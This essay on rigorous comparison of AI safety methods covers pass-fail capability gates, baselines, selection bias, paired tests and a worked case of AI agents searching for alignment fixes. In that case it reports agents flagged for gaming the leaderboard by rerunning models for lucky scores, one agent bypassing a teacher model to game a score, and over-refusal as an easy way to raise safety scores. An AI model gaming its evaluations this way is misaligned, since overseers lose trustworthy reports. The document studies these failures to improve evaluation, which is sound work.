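CALIBURN still beats SimNPO on biology in a rough comparison at matched general knowledge, so its lead does not come only from the pass mark. SimNPO scored 54.05% on hazardous biology and 56.11% on general knowledge after one pass through the training data. After two passes, it scored 27.10% and 47.37%. Choosing between those two models at random for each question could match CALIBURN's general knowledge score of 51.37%, but the hazardous biology score would be about 39%, compared with CALIBURN's 28.36%. A SimNPO run of intermediate length might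 do better than this mixture.

Low scores on these questions can also be hard to interpret, because each question has four options and guessing gives about 25%. Three other methods in the biology comparison scored between 24.2% and 24.7%, so the test can't show which of them removed the most knowledge.

A pass mark makes sense if a method that misses it would be unusable. Li and colleagues give the example of choosing features for a software product, where an invalid combination is worthless however cheap it is. Similarly, a hospital might reject any assistant that answers fewer than 95% of harmless medical questions. Differences among the methods that pass may still matter, so papers should also report the raw values.

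### Gains from different baselines

Reporting improvement instead of the final score can make the worse result look better. One common measure is the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closes:

(after − before) / (100 − before).

Suppose two research groups apply methods X and Y to different models, and both finished systems answer the same share of harmless requests.

| Harmful requests refused | Method X | Method Y |
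|---|---|---|
| Before (%) | 50 | 20 |
| After (%) | 75 | 66 |
| Gain (percentage points) | 25 | 46 |
| Share of the gap closed (%) | 50 | 57.5 |

Y has the larger gain and closes more of the gap, but X's finished system is better because it refuses more harmful requests and answers just as many harmless ones. Someone choosing a method for their own model still can't tell from these figures which would work better. X might have raised the weaker model from 20% to 70%, or only to 40%. As with the fairness methods Cruz and Hardt compared, a fair comparison needs equal starting points.

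Measuring gains instead of raw scores doesn't change the ranking of methods that start from the same model, because it subtracts the same number from every score or divides every score by the same positive number. *CSULoRA* (2026), which proposes another way to preserve safety during fine-tuning, calculates changes in safety and usefulness separately for each base model, so those changes can rank only methods applied to the same model.

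Even with one model, the choice of baseline can change how good a result looks. In *CSULoRA*'s tests, attacks succeeded 2.69% of the time against the original model and 60.58% after adversarial fine-tuning. With SPLoRA, a protective method, the rate was 50.19%, which is 10.4 points lower than with unprotected fine-tuning but 47.5 points higher than for the original model.

A weak baseline can make the same method look like a bigger improvement. *AutoTuneBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that speed up software, describes a program that ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive starting version but only 2.03 times as fast as the proper baseline, the version the search had improved on. *AutoTuneBench* reports the smaller figure. A safety paper can inflate its result in the same way by comparing its method with an unprotected model when a simple filter is available. Krishnamachari advises giving the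 absolute difference before the relative one and comparing a new method with the strongest reasonable alternative.

### When one operating point is enough

A comparison at a single operating point can be sound, because a deployed system usually runs at one setting. A company that must answer 95% of harmless requests doesn't need to know which method is best at 60%. It can compare the three invented methods only at 95% and choose C. This also takes much less computation than a full sweep when every setting needs a new training run.

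Researchers should fix the operating point for a stated use before anyone sees the results. Otherwise they can try several points and report the one at which their method wins. They should also define the point by a value of the guardrail metric, such as "95% of harmless requests answered", rather than by a value of the setting. With Chew and colleagues' two learning rates, for example, a researcher could have announced either one in advance and applied it equally to RMU and KL Min, and the result would still have depended on which one they chose.

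The required value should come from the intended use. For a chatbot, the limit on wrong refusals might depend on how many wrongly refused users the company's support staff can help. Krishnamachari makes the same point about the margin within which two systems count as equally good, which he prefers to base on something concrete, such as a service agreement or an energy budget, rather than on a round number.

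Krishnamachari also calls a single working point "an anecdote", which is a fair objection to a general claim. Testing one point can justify recommending a method for the use a paper describes, but recommending it to everyone requires testing more points.

### Checking a results table

A few checks catch most of these problems:

- **Compare the guardrail values before the safety scores.** If the safer method also answers fewer harmless requests, look for another setting of its rival with a similar answer rate. If the paper has none, the ranking at equal cost is unknown.
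- **Count the settings tried for each method.** *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), a comparison of training algorithms, recommends giving every competitor the same opportunity for tuning. "Default settings" beside a carefully tuned new method is a warning sign.
- **Find out how the researchers chose each row.** One method's safest checkpoint should not compete with another's most capable one.
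- **Look behind ticks, caps and rounded scores.** If the raw values are available, try a slightly stricter and a slightly looser limit.
- **Convert every improvement back into scores before and after.** Check that the methods started from the same model, and that the baseline is one somebody would actually use.
- **Check when and why the researchers chose the operating point.** A dated plan published before the experiment is the best evidence that they did not choose it for the result.

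## Noisy measurements and confirmation on fresh data

A plan published before the experiment stops researchers from choosing an operating point to suit their result, but their measurements still contain random error. A method that refuses 80% of harmful requests in the long run might refuse 77% of one set of 200 test prompts and 83% of another. When researchers measure many methods or settings and keep the one that scores best, random error has usually inflated its score.

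### The best of 150 equal methods

Suppose 150 methods are equally good, and each would answer 50% of questions correctly in the long run. Researchers score each one on 200 questions. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

If the errors are independent, the highest of 150 scores is on average about 2.65 standard errors too high. The best method therefore seems about 59% accurate, 9 points more than it would get on new questions. Picking the best of 150 is realistic, since Anthropic's AI agents did so in a search that the next section describes.

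*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that the option with the highest estimate will, on average, turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options, the average overestimate is 0.85 standard errors. It is smaller when the options differ in true value, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. According to a 2007 correction by Smith and Winkler, it is 0.54 standard errors if the true values are one standard error apart, and 0.07 if they are three apart.

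Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that covers both cases. Let e be the standard error, s the spread (standard deviation) of the methods' true scores, and κ the average value of the highest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. On a fresh set of questions, the winner's score is too high by an average of

κ × e² / √(s² + e²).

With 150 methods and a true spread of 3.5 points, equal to the standard error, the winner appears about 13 points better than average, but only about half of that lead is real. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which here means moving each score halfway back towards the average. The right adjustment depends on the true spread, which researchers have to estimate.

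### Loops that reuse the same questions

Hu and Tang studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposes up to four new versions, and the best replaces the current one if it scores higher on a fixed set of questions. This rule can bias the results even with a single proposal. If a change lowers true accuracy by one standard error, it will still look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and in those cases its measured effect will be on average 1.5 standard errors too high.

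In the main experiment, Hu and Tang compared each loop's final score with its accuracy on 600 questions that the loop had never used for selection. The score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. In a smaller test, they started a newer model from instructions that were already good and had it sort questions by type (TREC) and sort messages from bank customers (Banking77).

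| Task | Selection questions | Gain the loop reported (points) | Gain on held-out questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| TREC | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

With only 16 questions, the loops made no real progress despite large reported gains. The results are averages over four runs, so differences of a few points between the held-out gains are uncertain.

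### Fronts made of lucky points

Measurement noise can put several methods on a Pareto front by luck. Suppose researchers measure 150 identical methods on both harmful and harmless requests, with independent errors. Ignoring ties, an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/150, or 5.6, of them will be on the front. Because each point on a front is better than its neighbour on one metric and worse on the other, the plot will seem to show five or six different balances between safety and usefulness, even though all 150 methods have the same true operating point.

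Researchers in other fields noticed this long ago. *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) reports simulations in which repeated measurements of one solution gave a cloud of points, and the apparent front consisted of the best outliers from these clouds. At higher noise levels, measuring the chosen solutions again did not reproduce the front. Branke (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, argues that an evaluation should also count the bad choices that such errors cause. An operator may pick a point where the system appears to answer 95% of harmless requests but actually answers 91%, and might have preferred a different point had they known the true rate.

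### Settings that only just meet a limit

The same bias affects limits on the guardrail metric. Suppose an operator needs at least 90% of harmless requests answered and has six settings to choose from, with true answer rates of 92%, 91%, 90%, 89%, 88% and 87%. The operator tests each setting on a different set of 200 harmless prompts and keeps the strictest one whose measured answer rate is at least 90%. About 58% of the time, at least one of the three settings below the limit will pass by luck, and the operator will choose a setting that breaks the limit. Detector thresholds have the same problem when the calibration set is small, even if the data don't change.

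*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes a remedy called learn-then-test. It assumes that every setting breaks the limit, and keeps a setting only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption for that setting. It also adjusts for the number of settings tested, so that the chance of keeping any setting that breaks the limit stays below a chosen level, such as 5%.

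This protection reduces safety somewhat, because the operator has to use a looser setting. With 200 prompts and a limit of 90%, a single setting passes only if the model answers at least 94% of the test prompts. If the operator tests six settings and divides the 5% equally among them, each needs at least 95%. More data reduces the loss of safety, and with 2,000 prompts a single setting needs only about 91%.

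### A study of steering limits

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested whether steering settings chosen under a capability limit still stay within that limit on new questions. Raj applied contrastive activation addition (CAA), a common steering method, to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The seven behaviours studied were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, preference for immediate reward and coordination with other AIs. Raj steered each behaviour up and down in each model, which made 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

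For each combination, the procedure was:

1. Compute the steering direction from one set of examples, and use a second set to choose the layer where steering works best.
2. At that layer, try strengths up to 2 in steps of 0.5. Measure the change in accuracy on three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense).
3. Calculate a 95% lower confidence bound for each change, which is a cautious estimate of how bad the loss could be. Reject the strength if any bound shows a loss larger than the budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.
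4. Choose the remaining strength with the largest effect on the behaviour, or leave the model unsteered if none helps.
5. Freeze that choice and test it on new examples of the behaviour and new benchmark questions.

A frozen operating point "survived" if the lower bound on its behavioural effect was above zero and all three capability bounds were again within the budget.

| Capability budget (points) | Combinations steered, out of 56 | Survived | Survival rate (%) |
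|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 9 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 55 | 40 | 72.7 |
| 5 | 56 | 43 | 76.8 |

Steering changed the probability of the targeted answer by an average of 12.5 points on the data used for selection and 12.4 points on new data. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 operating points still had a confirmed effect on behaviour, but only nine met the capability limit again.

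The other 15 may still have reduced capability by no more than 1 point. Raj acknowledges that wide confidence bounds may explain some of the failures. The new ARC-Challenge test had 1,172 questions. If steering turned 2.5% of the answers from right to wrong and 2.5% from wrong to right, accuracy wouldn't change, but the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy would still be more than 1 point below zero. Testing against a 1-point limit therefore requires more questions. Many more survive at a 3-point limit than at a 1-point limit, probably because of both the looser limit and the size of the test.

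Meeting the limit also did not protect other capabilities. At the operating points chosen for the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by an average of 10.24 points. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 6.63% on Wikipedia articles. The maths test had only 64 questions, so the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 combinations, but the average loss was much larger than the 3 points allowed on the protected benchmarks.

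The behavioural tests were multiple-choice, and their results did not always hold for free writing. Steering raised and lowered an AI judge's sycophancy scores as intended, but steering in either direction raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. An operator who steered a model away from hallucination based on the multiple-choice results could have made its writing worse.

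### Separate data for choosing and confirming

The most direct remedy for selection bias is to choose methods and settings on one set of data and report results on another. Researchers should split the test items before they start, use only the first part to make these choices, freeze them, and test them once on the second part. If a frozen setting fails, they should report the failure, because choosing another setting would turn the confirmation data into selection data. Cruz and Hardt followed this order in their test of fairness methods.

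Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mind the Gap* that some settings on the selected front will be dominated on the fresh data. If researchers drop those settings and draw a new front from the rest, they are selecting on the test data, and the result is again too optimistic. An operator could easily have chosen one of the dropped settings, so the plot should include every setting from the selected front.

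Splitting the data leaves fewer items for choosing a method and for confirming the choice. It makes the reported score less inflated but doesn't necessarily lead to a better method. Hu and Tang tried a rule that chose a rewrite on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 questions in total, loops using this rule ended 1.6 points below loops that accepted every apparent improvement, although the difference could be chance.

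A separate audit that scored the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions was more useful. It takes 128 evaluations, about a tenth of what a 16-question loop uses. It removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is still too large to confirm a small improvement, which would take a few hundred questions.

Splitting is not always the best correction. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared several corrections in simulated experiments. When the options were similar, cross-fitting was the least biased. It uses each part of the data in turn to choose the winner and the rest to measure it. When one option was much better, the uncorrected score worked best, because there was little bias to remove and corrections add random error.

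### Paired differences

Researchers can often get a much more precise comparison by running both methods on the same items. For each item i, they calculate the difference dᵢ between the two methods' scores. The standard error of the average difference is

SE = SD(d) / √N,

where SD(d) is the standard deviation of the differences and N is the number of items.

Suppose method A refuses 400 of 500 harmful prompts and method B refuses 380, a lead of 4 points for A. If the two methods were tested on different prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from about −1 to 9 points, so B could be better. If they were tested on the same prompts and their results differed on only 40, with A alone refusing 30 and B alone refusing 10, the interval is about 1.5 to 6.5 points, and A is clearly ahead. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 4 points, researchers would need about 1,700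 prompts per method when the prompts are different and about 385 when they are the same.

Language models can also give different answers each time they are asked the same question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates how large a gap in scores must be to reach statistical significance on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The gap must be 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 if researchers also average over many answers to each problem.

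Pairing requires no extra runs if item-by-item results are available for both methods, but a rival method's published average is not enough. Averaging several answers to each question multiplies the number of answers the models must generate. Counting ten answers to one question as ten independent questions would also make the error look too small. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, avoids this by resampling whole questions with all of their answers.

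### Confidence bands around a curve

Bootstrapping extends these intervals to a whole trade-off curve:

1. Draw a new test set of the same size from the original items, with replacement, so that some items appear twice and others not at all. Do this separately for harmful and harmless prompts.
2. Recalculate both methods' curves on the new set, and record the difference between them at each guardrail value.
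3. Repeat thousands of times. At each guardrail value, the middle 95% of the recorded differences forms the band.

Bootstrapping must keep each item's results for every method and setting together to preserve the pairing. It takes very little computation because it needs no further model runs. The band applies to one guardrail value at a time, so the chance that the true difference falls outside it somewhere along the curve is higher than 5%. The band also doesn't correct for selection. If researchers chose a setting because it did well on these items, the band will be centred on a score that is too high.

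### Several training seeds

Resampling test items cannot show how a method would perform if researchers retrained the model. A number called the seed controls the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. In unlearning experiments, researchers often train one model and run the unlearning method on it several times with different seeds. The NeurIPS unlearning competition also relied on single training seeds.

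Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, tested this practice on image classifiers. They trained each model with 75 seeds and ran unlearning ten times on each result. If V₁ is the variance due to training, V₂ the variance due to unlearning, I the number of training seeds and J the number of unlearning seeds for each, the variance of the average result is

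(V₁ + V₂ / J) / I.

Increasing J reduces only the second term. For an unlearning method called UNSIR, the average variances in accuracy on the class to be forgotten were V₁ = 38.6 and V₂ = 22.9. Ten unlearning runs give a standard error of 6.4 points if they all share one training seed, but 2.5 points if each uses a different training seed. Repeated runs on one model can be even more misleading for deterministic methods. A corrected version of one such method, SSD, gives the same result every time on one model, but its results varied by about 21 points between training seeds.

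Lanyon and colleagues calculate that estimating UNSIR's forgetting to within 1 point either way would take an average of 184 training seeds, which is about two days of training even for these small models. The number varies enormously between methods, and some need only one or two seeds. A pilot with a few seeds can show whether training variation matters. Researchers who can do only one training run should limit their conclusion to the model it produces.

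### When two curves count as different

Before testing, researchers should choose the guardrail values at which to compare methods A and B, and the smallest safety difference that would matter, such as 2 points. At each value, they then compute a confidence interval for A's safety lead over B. A counts as better if the whole interval is above 2 points, B counts as better if it is all below −2, and the methods count as practically equal if it lies between −2 and 2. Otherwise, the result is undecided. Many small studies will be undecided under this rule, and only more data can resolve them.

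The chance of a false winner also grows with the number of comparisons. Comparing three methods pairwise at three guardrail values takes nine tests. If the methods are equal and the tests independent, the chance of at least one false winner at the 5% level is 37%. *evalci* offers Holm's correction, which tests the smallest p-value against 0.05/9, the next against 0.05/8 and so on, stopping at the first failure. A claim that method A beats method B at every chosen value doesn't need this correction, because A has to pass every test.

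Researchers can check the whole procedure by comparing a method with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If the procedure often shows a difference in a test like this, its error bars are too narrow. The paper also cites a finding that standard errors from typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

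Feurer and colleagues propose a rule for comparing two methods by hypervolume. After choosing settings on validation data, they calculate the hypervolume of two fronts for each method, an optimistic one from the chosen settings that did best on test data and a pessimistic one from those that did worst. One method wins if its pessimistic hypervolume is higher than the other's optimistic hypervolume. They tried the rule on two algorithms that predict credit risk.

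| Configurations tried | Random forest, pessimistic to optimistic | Linear model, pessimistic to optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 to 0.583 | 0.597 to 0.599 |
| 100 | 0.597 to 0.613 | 0.563 to 0.580 |
| 200 | 0.606 to 0.627 | 0.586 to 0.599 |
| 500 | 0.572 to 0.638 | 0.564 to 0.592 |

The linear model wins after 50 configurations and the random forest after 200, but after 500 the ranges overlap. By the same rule, the random forest also wins after 100, although Feurer and colleagues call that result undecided. Between 200 and 500 configurations, the random forest's hypervolume on the validation data rose from 0.643 to 0.656 while its pessimistic value on the test data fell, so the validation gain came partly from settings that scored well by chance.

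Even after 200 configurations, the random forest's front did not dominate the linear model's. The ranges also leave out random error in the test scores, which was probably large because the test set had only about 200 people. Bootstrapping the test set would add that error to the ranges, and might leave the result after 200 configurations undecided too.

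## AI agents that search for safety methods: a worked case

AI agents can now search for safety methods on their own, and they try far more than human researchers would. This makes it more important how the methods are compared, because a long search tends to find methods with flaws that the score does not penalise. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a large search of this kind at Anthropic. The paper is unusually open about side effects, so readers can see which ones its rule for comparing methods let through.

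### The search, the score and the gate

The agents worked on ten alignment failures, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to fix a small open model. Each agent read earlier research and its teammates' results, wrote up a new training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and submitted it to a separate program for scoring. The score went on a shared leaderboard, and the agent started again. Altogether the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

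Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap to perfect performance that it closes, and its overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks scores the cube root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 43%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, however well it does on the others.

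The comparison used capability only as a pass/fail check. Each trained model answered 300 questions from MMLU, 200 maths problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. A method failed if the 95% confidence interval for its score on any of the three tests lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

### What the gate let through

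All ten winning methods passed, and all ten made the model worse at following instructions.

| Alignment failure | Safety gap closed by the winner (%) | Change in IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96 | lower |
| Deception | 82 | 9.5 to 12 points lower |
| Prompt injection | 79 | 9.5 to 12 points lower |
| Jailbreaks | 67 | 9.5 to 12 points lower |
| Social bias | 60 | lower |
| Privacy violation | 57 | 9.5 to 12 points lower |
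| Power seeking | 41 | lower |
| Hallucination | 40 | 9.5 to 12 points lower |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39 | lower |
| Sycophancy | 26 | lower |

Scores dropped less on the other two tests. MMLU scores stayed level or rose for eight of the ten winners, and GSM8K scores did for seven. But the winner on reward hacking lost 10 points on GSM8K, and the winner on social bias lost 5.

A loss of 12 points can pass because the gate compares two wide intervals. If a model passes a share p of n prompts, its 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on each side. Let p₀ be the untrained model's score and p₁ the trained model's. With 200 prompts, the intervals separate only when

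p₀ − p₁ > 1.96 × [√(p₀(1 − p₀)/200) + √(p₁(1 − p₁)/200)].

If the untrained model scores 80%, the two terms are 5.5 and 6.5 points. They add up to a limit of 12 points, so the trained model fails only if it scores below 68%. The limit is about 11 points if the untrained model scores 85% and 13 if it scores 70%. Chen and colleagues give the same range, 11 to 13 points, and acknowledge that passing the gate rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. Even a method whose true loss is right at the limit would pass about half the time.

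Using more prompts would lower the limit, but slowly. With 800 prompts instead of 200, the limit for a model that starts at 80% would still be about 6 points. A better test would lower it without extra prompts. With 200 prompts, the usual test for a difference between two independent scores would reject a drop of about 8.4 points for the same model, because it accounts for random errors in the two scores partly cancelling, while the gate's rule adds them in full.

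Both models also answered the same prompts, so a paired test is possible. Suppose the untrained model passes 160 of the 200 prompts. The trained model fails 28 of those and passes 8 of the other 40, for a total of 140. This 10-point loss would pass the gate, but its paired 95% interval is about 4 to 16 points, which excludes zero.

The IFEval losses are unlikely to be due to chance. If training had no effect and the ten results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The results are not independent, because the ten searches used only five different models, but even five independent scores would all fall by chance only 3% of the time. The true losses may be slightly larger than measured, because a method could win only if it passed the gate on these same prompts.

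Some descriptions of the result convey more of this than others. Anthropic wrote in its public summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". Another version of the report, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), has a more modest title and describes general capability as "largely" preserved. This description is closer to the data, but anyone deploying one of these models would still want to know about the 12 points.

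### Ranking at unequal capability

Once a method passed the gate, the leaderboard ranked it by safety alone, so preserving more capability did not improve its rank. A method that lowered the IFEval score by 10 points would beat one that didn't lower it at all if the first closed slightly more of the safety gap. The agents did try to protect capability, and 63% of their methods included a component for keeping the model close to its original behaviour.

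Matching capability matters most when comparing the agents' methods with people's ideas. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures, and trained models with each idea using three random seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents' best method closed 82% of the gap and the best human idea closed 68%. But the agents' method also lost at least 9.5 points on IFEval, so its 14-point lead might not hold at equal capability, depending on how much the human idea lost.

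Human ideas that failed the gate scored zero. The only human idea for power seeking closed 23% of the safety gap but failed the gate, while the agents' winning method closed 41%. A milder version of the human method might have passed, but the score of zero doesn't show whether it would have kept most of its benefit or very little. One human proposal for deception included a step to handle this problem. If the model failed a capability check, the training program would mix its weights with the original ones and test it again.

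A method that passes the gate still scores zero if it fails to improve even one benchmark, because the score is a geometric mean. This must have happened to any of the nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias that passed the gate, since all nine scored zero. An agent that got a zero for this reason could see which benchmark was responsible and fix the problem in its next attempt. The human researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal but never saw a score, so they couldn't revise their ideas in this way.

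Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. They see the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for humans to refine, at about $4 an hour in model costs, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the researchers. That conclusion seems sound even if the 82% and 68% aren't comparable. The chart in Anthropic's summary is easier to misread. It shows 85% for the agents on deception beside 20% for the humans, but the 85% is the average of the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas.

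### Better scores on the other side of the gate

In two further searches, the agents trained larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week. The safety scores came from Petri, a tool in which one AI system holds a probing conversation with the model and another rates its behaviour. These searches had an additional gate for over-refusal, rated from 1 (none, or only justified refusals) to 10. A submission failed if the confidence interval for its average rating was entirely above the untrained model's interval.

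| Submission | Safety score | Over-refusal rating (95% interval) | Gate's limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, best that passed | 21.6 | 1.047 (1.024 to 1.071) | 1.024 | pass |
| GLM, highest score | 48.0 | 1.871 (1.719 to 2.028) | 1.024 | fail |
| Qwen, best that passed | 38.7 | 1.015 (1.004 to 1.030) | 1.005 | pass |
| Qwen, best that failed on over-refusal alone | 42.8 | 1.034 (1.011 to 1.061) | 1.005 | fail |

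Both winners only just passed the over-refusal check, as one would expect from a long search under a limit if refusing more is the easiest way to gain safety. Every GLM submission that scored between the winner and the top entry failed the check. Without it, the search would have ended with a model that refused much more.

Neither GLM submission is better on both safety and over-refusal, so an operator could reasonably want either. An average over-refusal rating of 1.871 would result, for instance, if about 22% of the conversations were rated 5 (over-cautious about a request with both harmless and harmful uses) and the rest 1. Many companies would reject that, but some would accept it for a safety score more than twice as high. The Qwen case is stranger because the gate accepts one submission and discards the one with the higher safety score, even though their over-refusal intervals overlap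 and their averages differ by only 0.019 on a ten-point scale.

Chen and colleagues scored 340 GLM submissions and 227 Qwen submissions on safety and over-refusal. They plotted the safety scores in order of submission and marked the rejected submissions. Plotting these scores against the over-refusal ratings would show how much safety improves as over-refusal increases, and would require no new experiments.

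### Lucky scores and checks on new data

Some agents tried to exploit the noise in the scores. A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had rerun the same model in the hope of a higher score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Its reasoning is correct, because the optimizer's curse inflates the best of several scores even when they all come from the same model.

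One lucky re-run reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the flagged attempts became a winning method. A leaderboard could remove the incentive to re-run a model for a lucky score by averaging the scores from all of its runs instead of keeping the highest.

Chen and colleagues also had three safeguards against methods that merely suited the scored benchmarks:

- They kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten.
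- They audited the selected methods with Petri, using scenarios that appeared in no benchmark. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and length of conversation.
- They applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements remained.

These checks are good evidence that the methods reduce the targeted failures. They don't show that the winning method is the best of those tried, because they mostly compare it with an untrained model, and none makes the comparison at equal capability.

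A smaller experiment suggests that the top of the leaderboard may not mean much. Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit four methods from different parts of the ranking for each of two failures. On its scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the results were:

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
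| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About halfway up | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The method in the middle of the ranking did about as well as the winner on deception and nearly as well on prompt injection. There are too few methods to rule out a slow rise in benefit above that point, and Chen and colleagues leave the question open. But if a mid-ranked method also kept more capability than the winner, it would be the better choice, and a leaderboard based on safety alone would not show that.

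### A proposal for a matched comparison

Chen and colleagues did not compare methods at equal capability, but the models they trained would make that comparison possible. Nobody has yet reported trying the procedure proposed below.

Without running new evaluations, researchers could start by plotting safety against IFEval for every method already scored, including those that failed the gate. The plot would show whether any method nearly matched the winner's safety score with a much smaller loss on IFEval. Researchers would then need to retest any promising methods on new prompts.

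The second step would use weight mixing to match the agents' winners with the human ideas:

1. Choose an acceptable loss on IFEval, such as 3 points.
2. Take the winner for each failure and all the human ideas, including those that failed the gate.
3. Mix each model's weights with the untrained model's, and search for the largest share of trained weights that keeps the loss within 3 points. Leave a model unmixed if it already meets the limit.
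4. Check MMLU and GSM8K too, and use a smaller share if either has fallen too far. The winner on reward hacking would need this because of its loss on GSM8K.
5. Measure IFEval again on new prompts, run the safety benchmarks on the mixed models and report paired confidence intervals for the differences.

On deception, the result would be easy to interpret if the human idea already lost about 3 points, since it would keep its 68%. If the agents' winner still closed 75% of the gap after mixing, it would beat the human idea at that level of capability. If it closed only 60%, the human idea would be better for anyone who can accept a loss of 3 points but not 10.

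The 200 IFEval prompts are too few to measure the loss precisely. If the trained and untrained models get different results on 10% of the prompts, the 95% interval for the loss extends about 4.4 points either way with 200 prompts and 2 points with 1,000. Researchers could write more prompts of the same kinds fairly easily, because a program checks the answers.

The comparison would need a moderate amount of computing. If each capability check takes 20 minutes on one GPU and the search needs six, the search would take two hours per model. Each safety benchmark takes up to about 30 minutes, so five would add at most two and a half hours. Ten winners and 30 human ideas with three seeds each would make 100 models and require about 450 GPU-hours. Training 1,601 methods for half an hour each would take about 800 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour, the comparison would cost around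 $1,800, plus fees for the AI judges that some benchmarks use. Testing only the winners and the best human idea for each failure would take about 140 GPU-hours.

As in the unlearning tests, mixing may suit some methods better than others. The geometric mean could also drop suddenly to zero if mixing cancels the improvement on one benchmark, so researchers should also report each benchmark separately.

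### How other agent searches handle the trade-off

No 2026 benchmark of agents doing safety research appears to score a whole front or a matched point. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an earlier study, used a single score. Its agents looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker model as its teacher. The score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that the strong model recovered. The agents reached 0.97, compared with 0.23 for methods that two researchers had tuned for a week. A single score suits this task better because the aim is to improve performance, with no obvious second quantity to sacrifice. However, one agent still gamed the score on maths problems by bypassing the teacher and telling the strong model to pick the most common answer.

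*SHE* (2026) automatically improves an agent's harness, the software that supplies the agent's context and tools and applies safety checks. Its stated goal is to raise a safety score subject to a constraint on usefulness. This constraint is much like the capability gate.

*MOAE* (2026) comes closest to scoring a front, although it concerns AI agents in general, not safety research. It measures several objectives after each complete run, keeps the candidates that no other candidate dominates, and applies the user's preference only at deployment. A search for safety methods could likewise keep the best method found at each level of capability. The GLM search would then have given operators a choice of methods with safety scores between 21.6 and 48.0, each with its over-refusal rating, instead of a single winner at the gate's limit.
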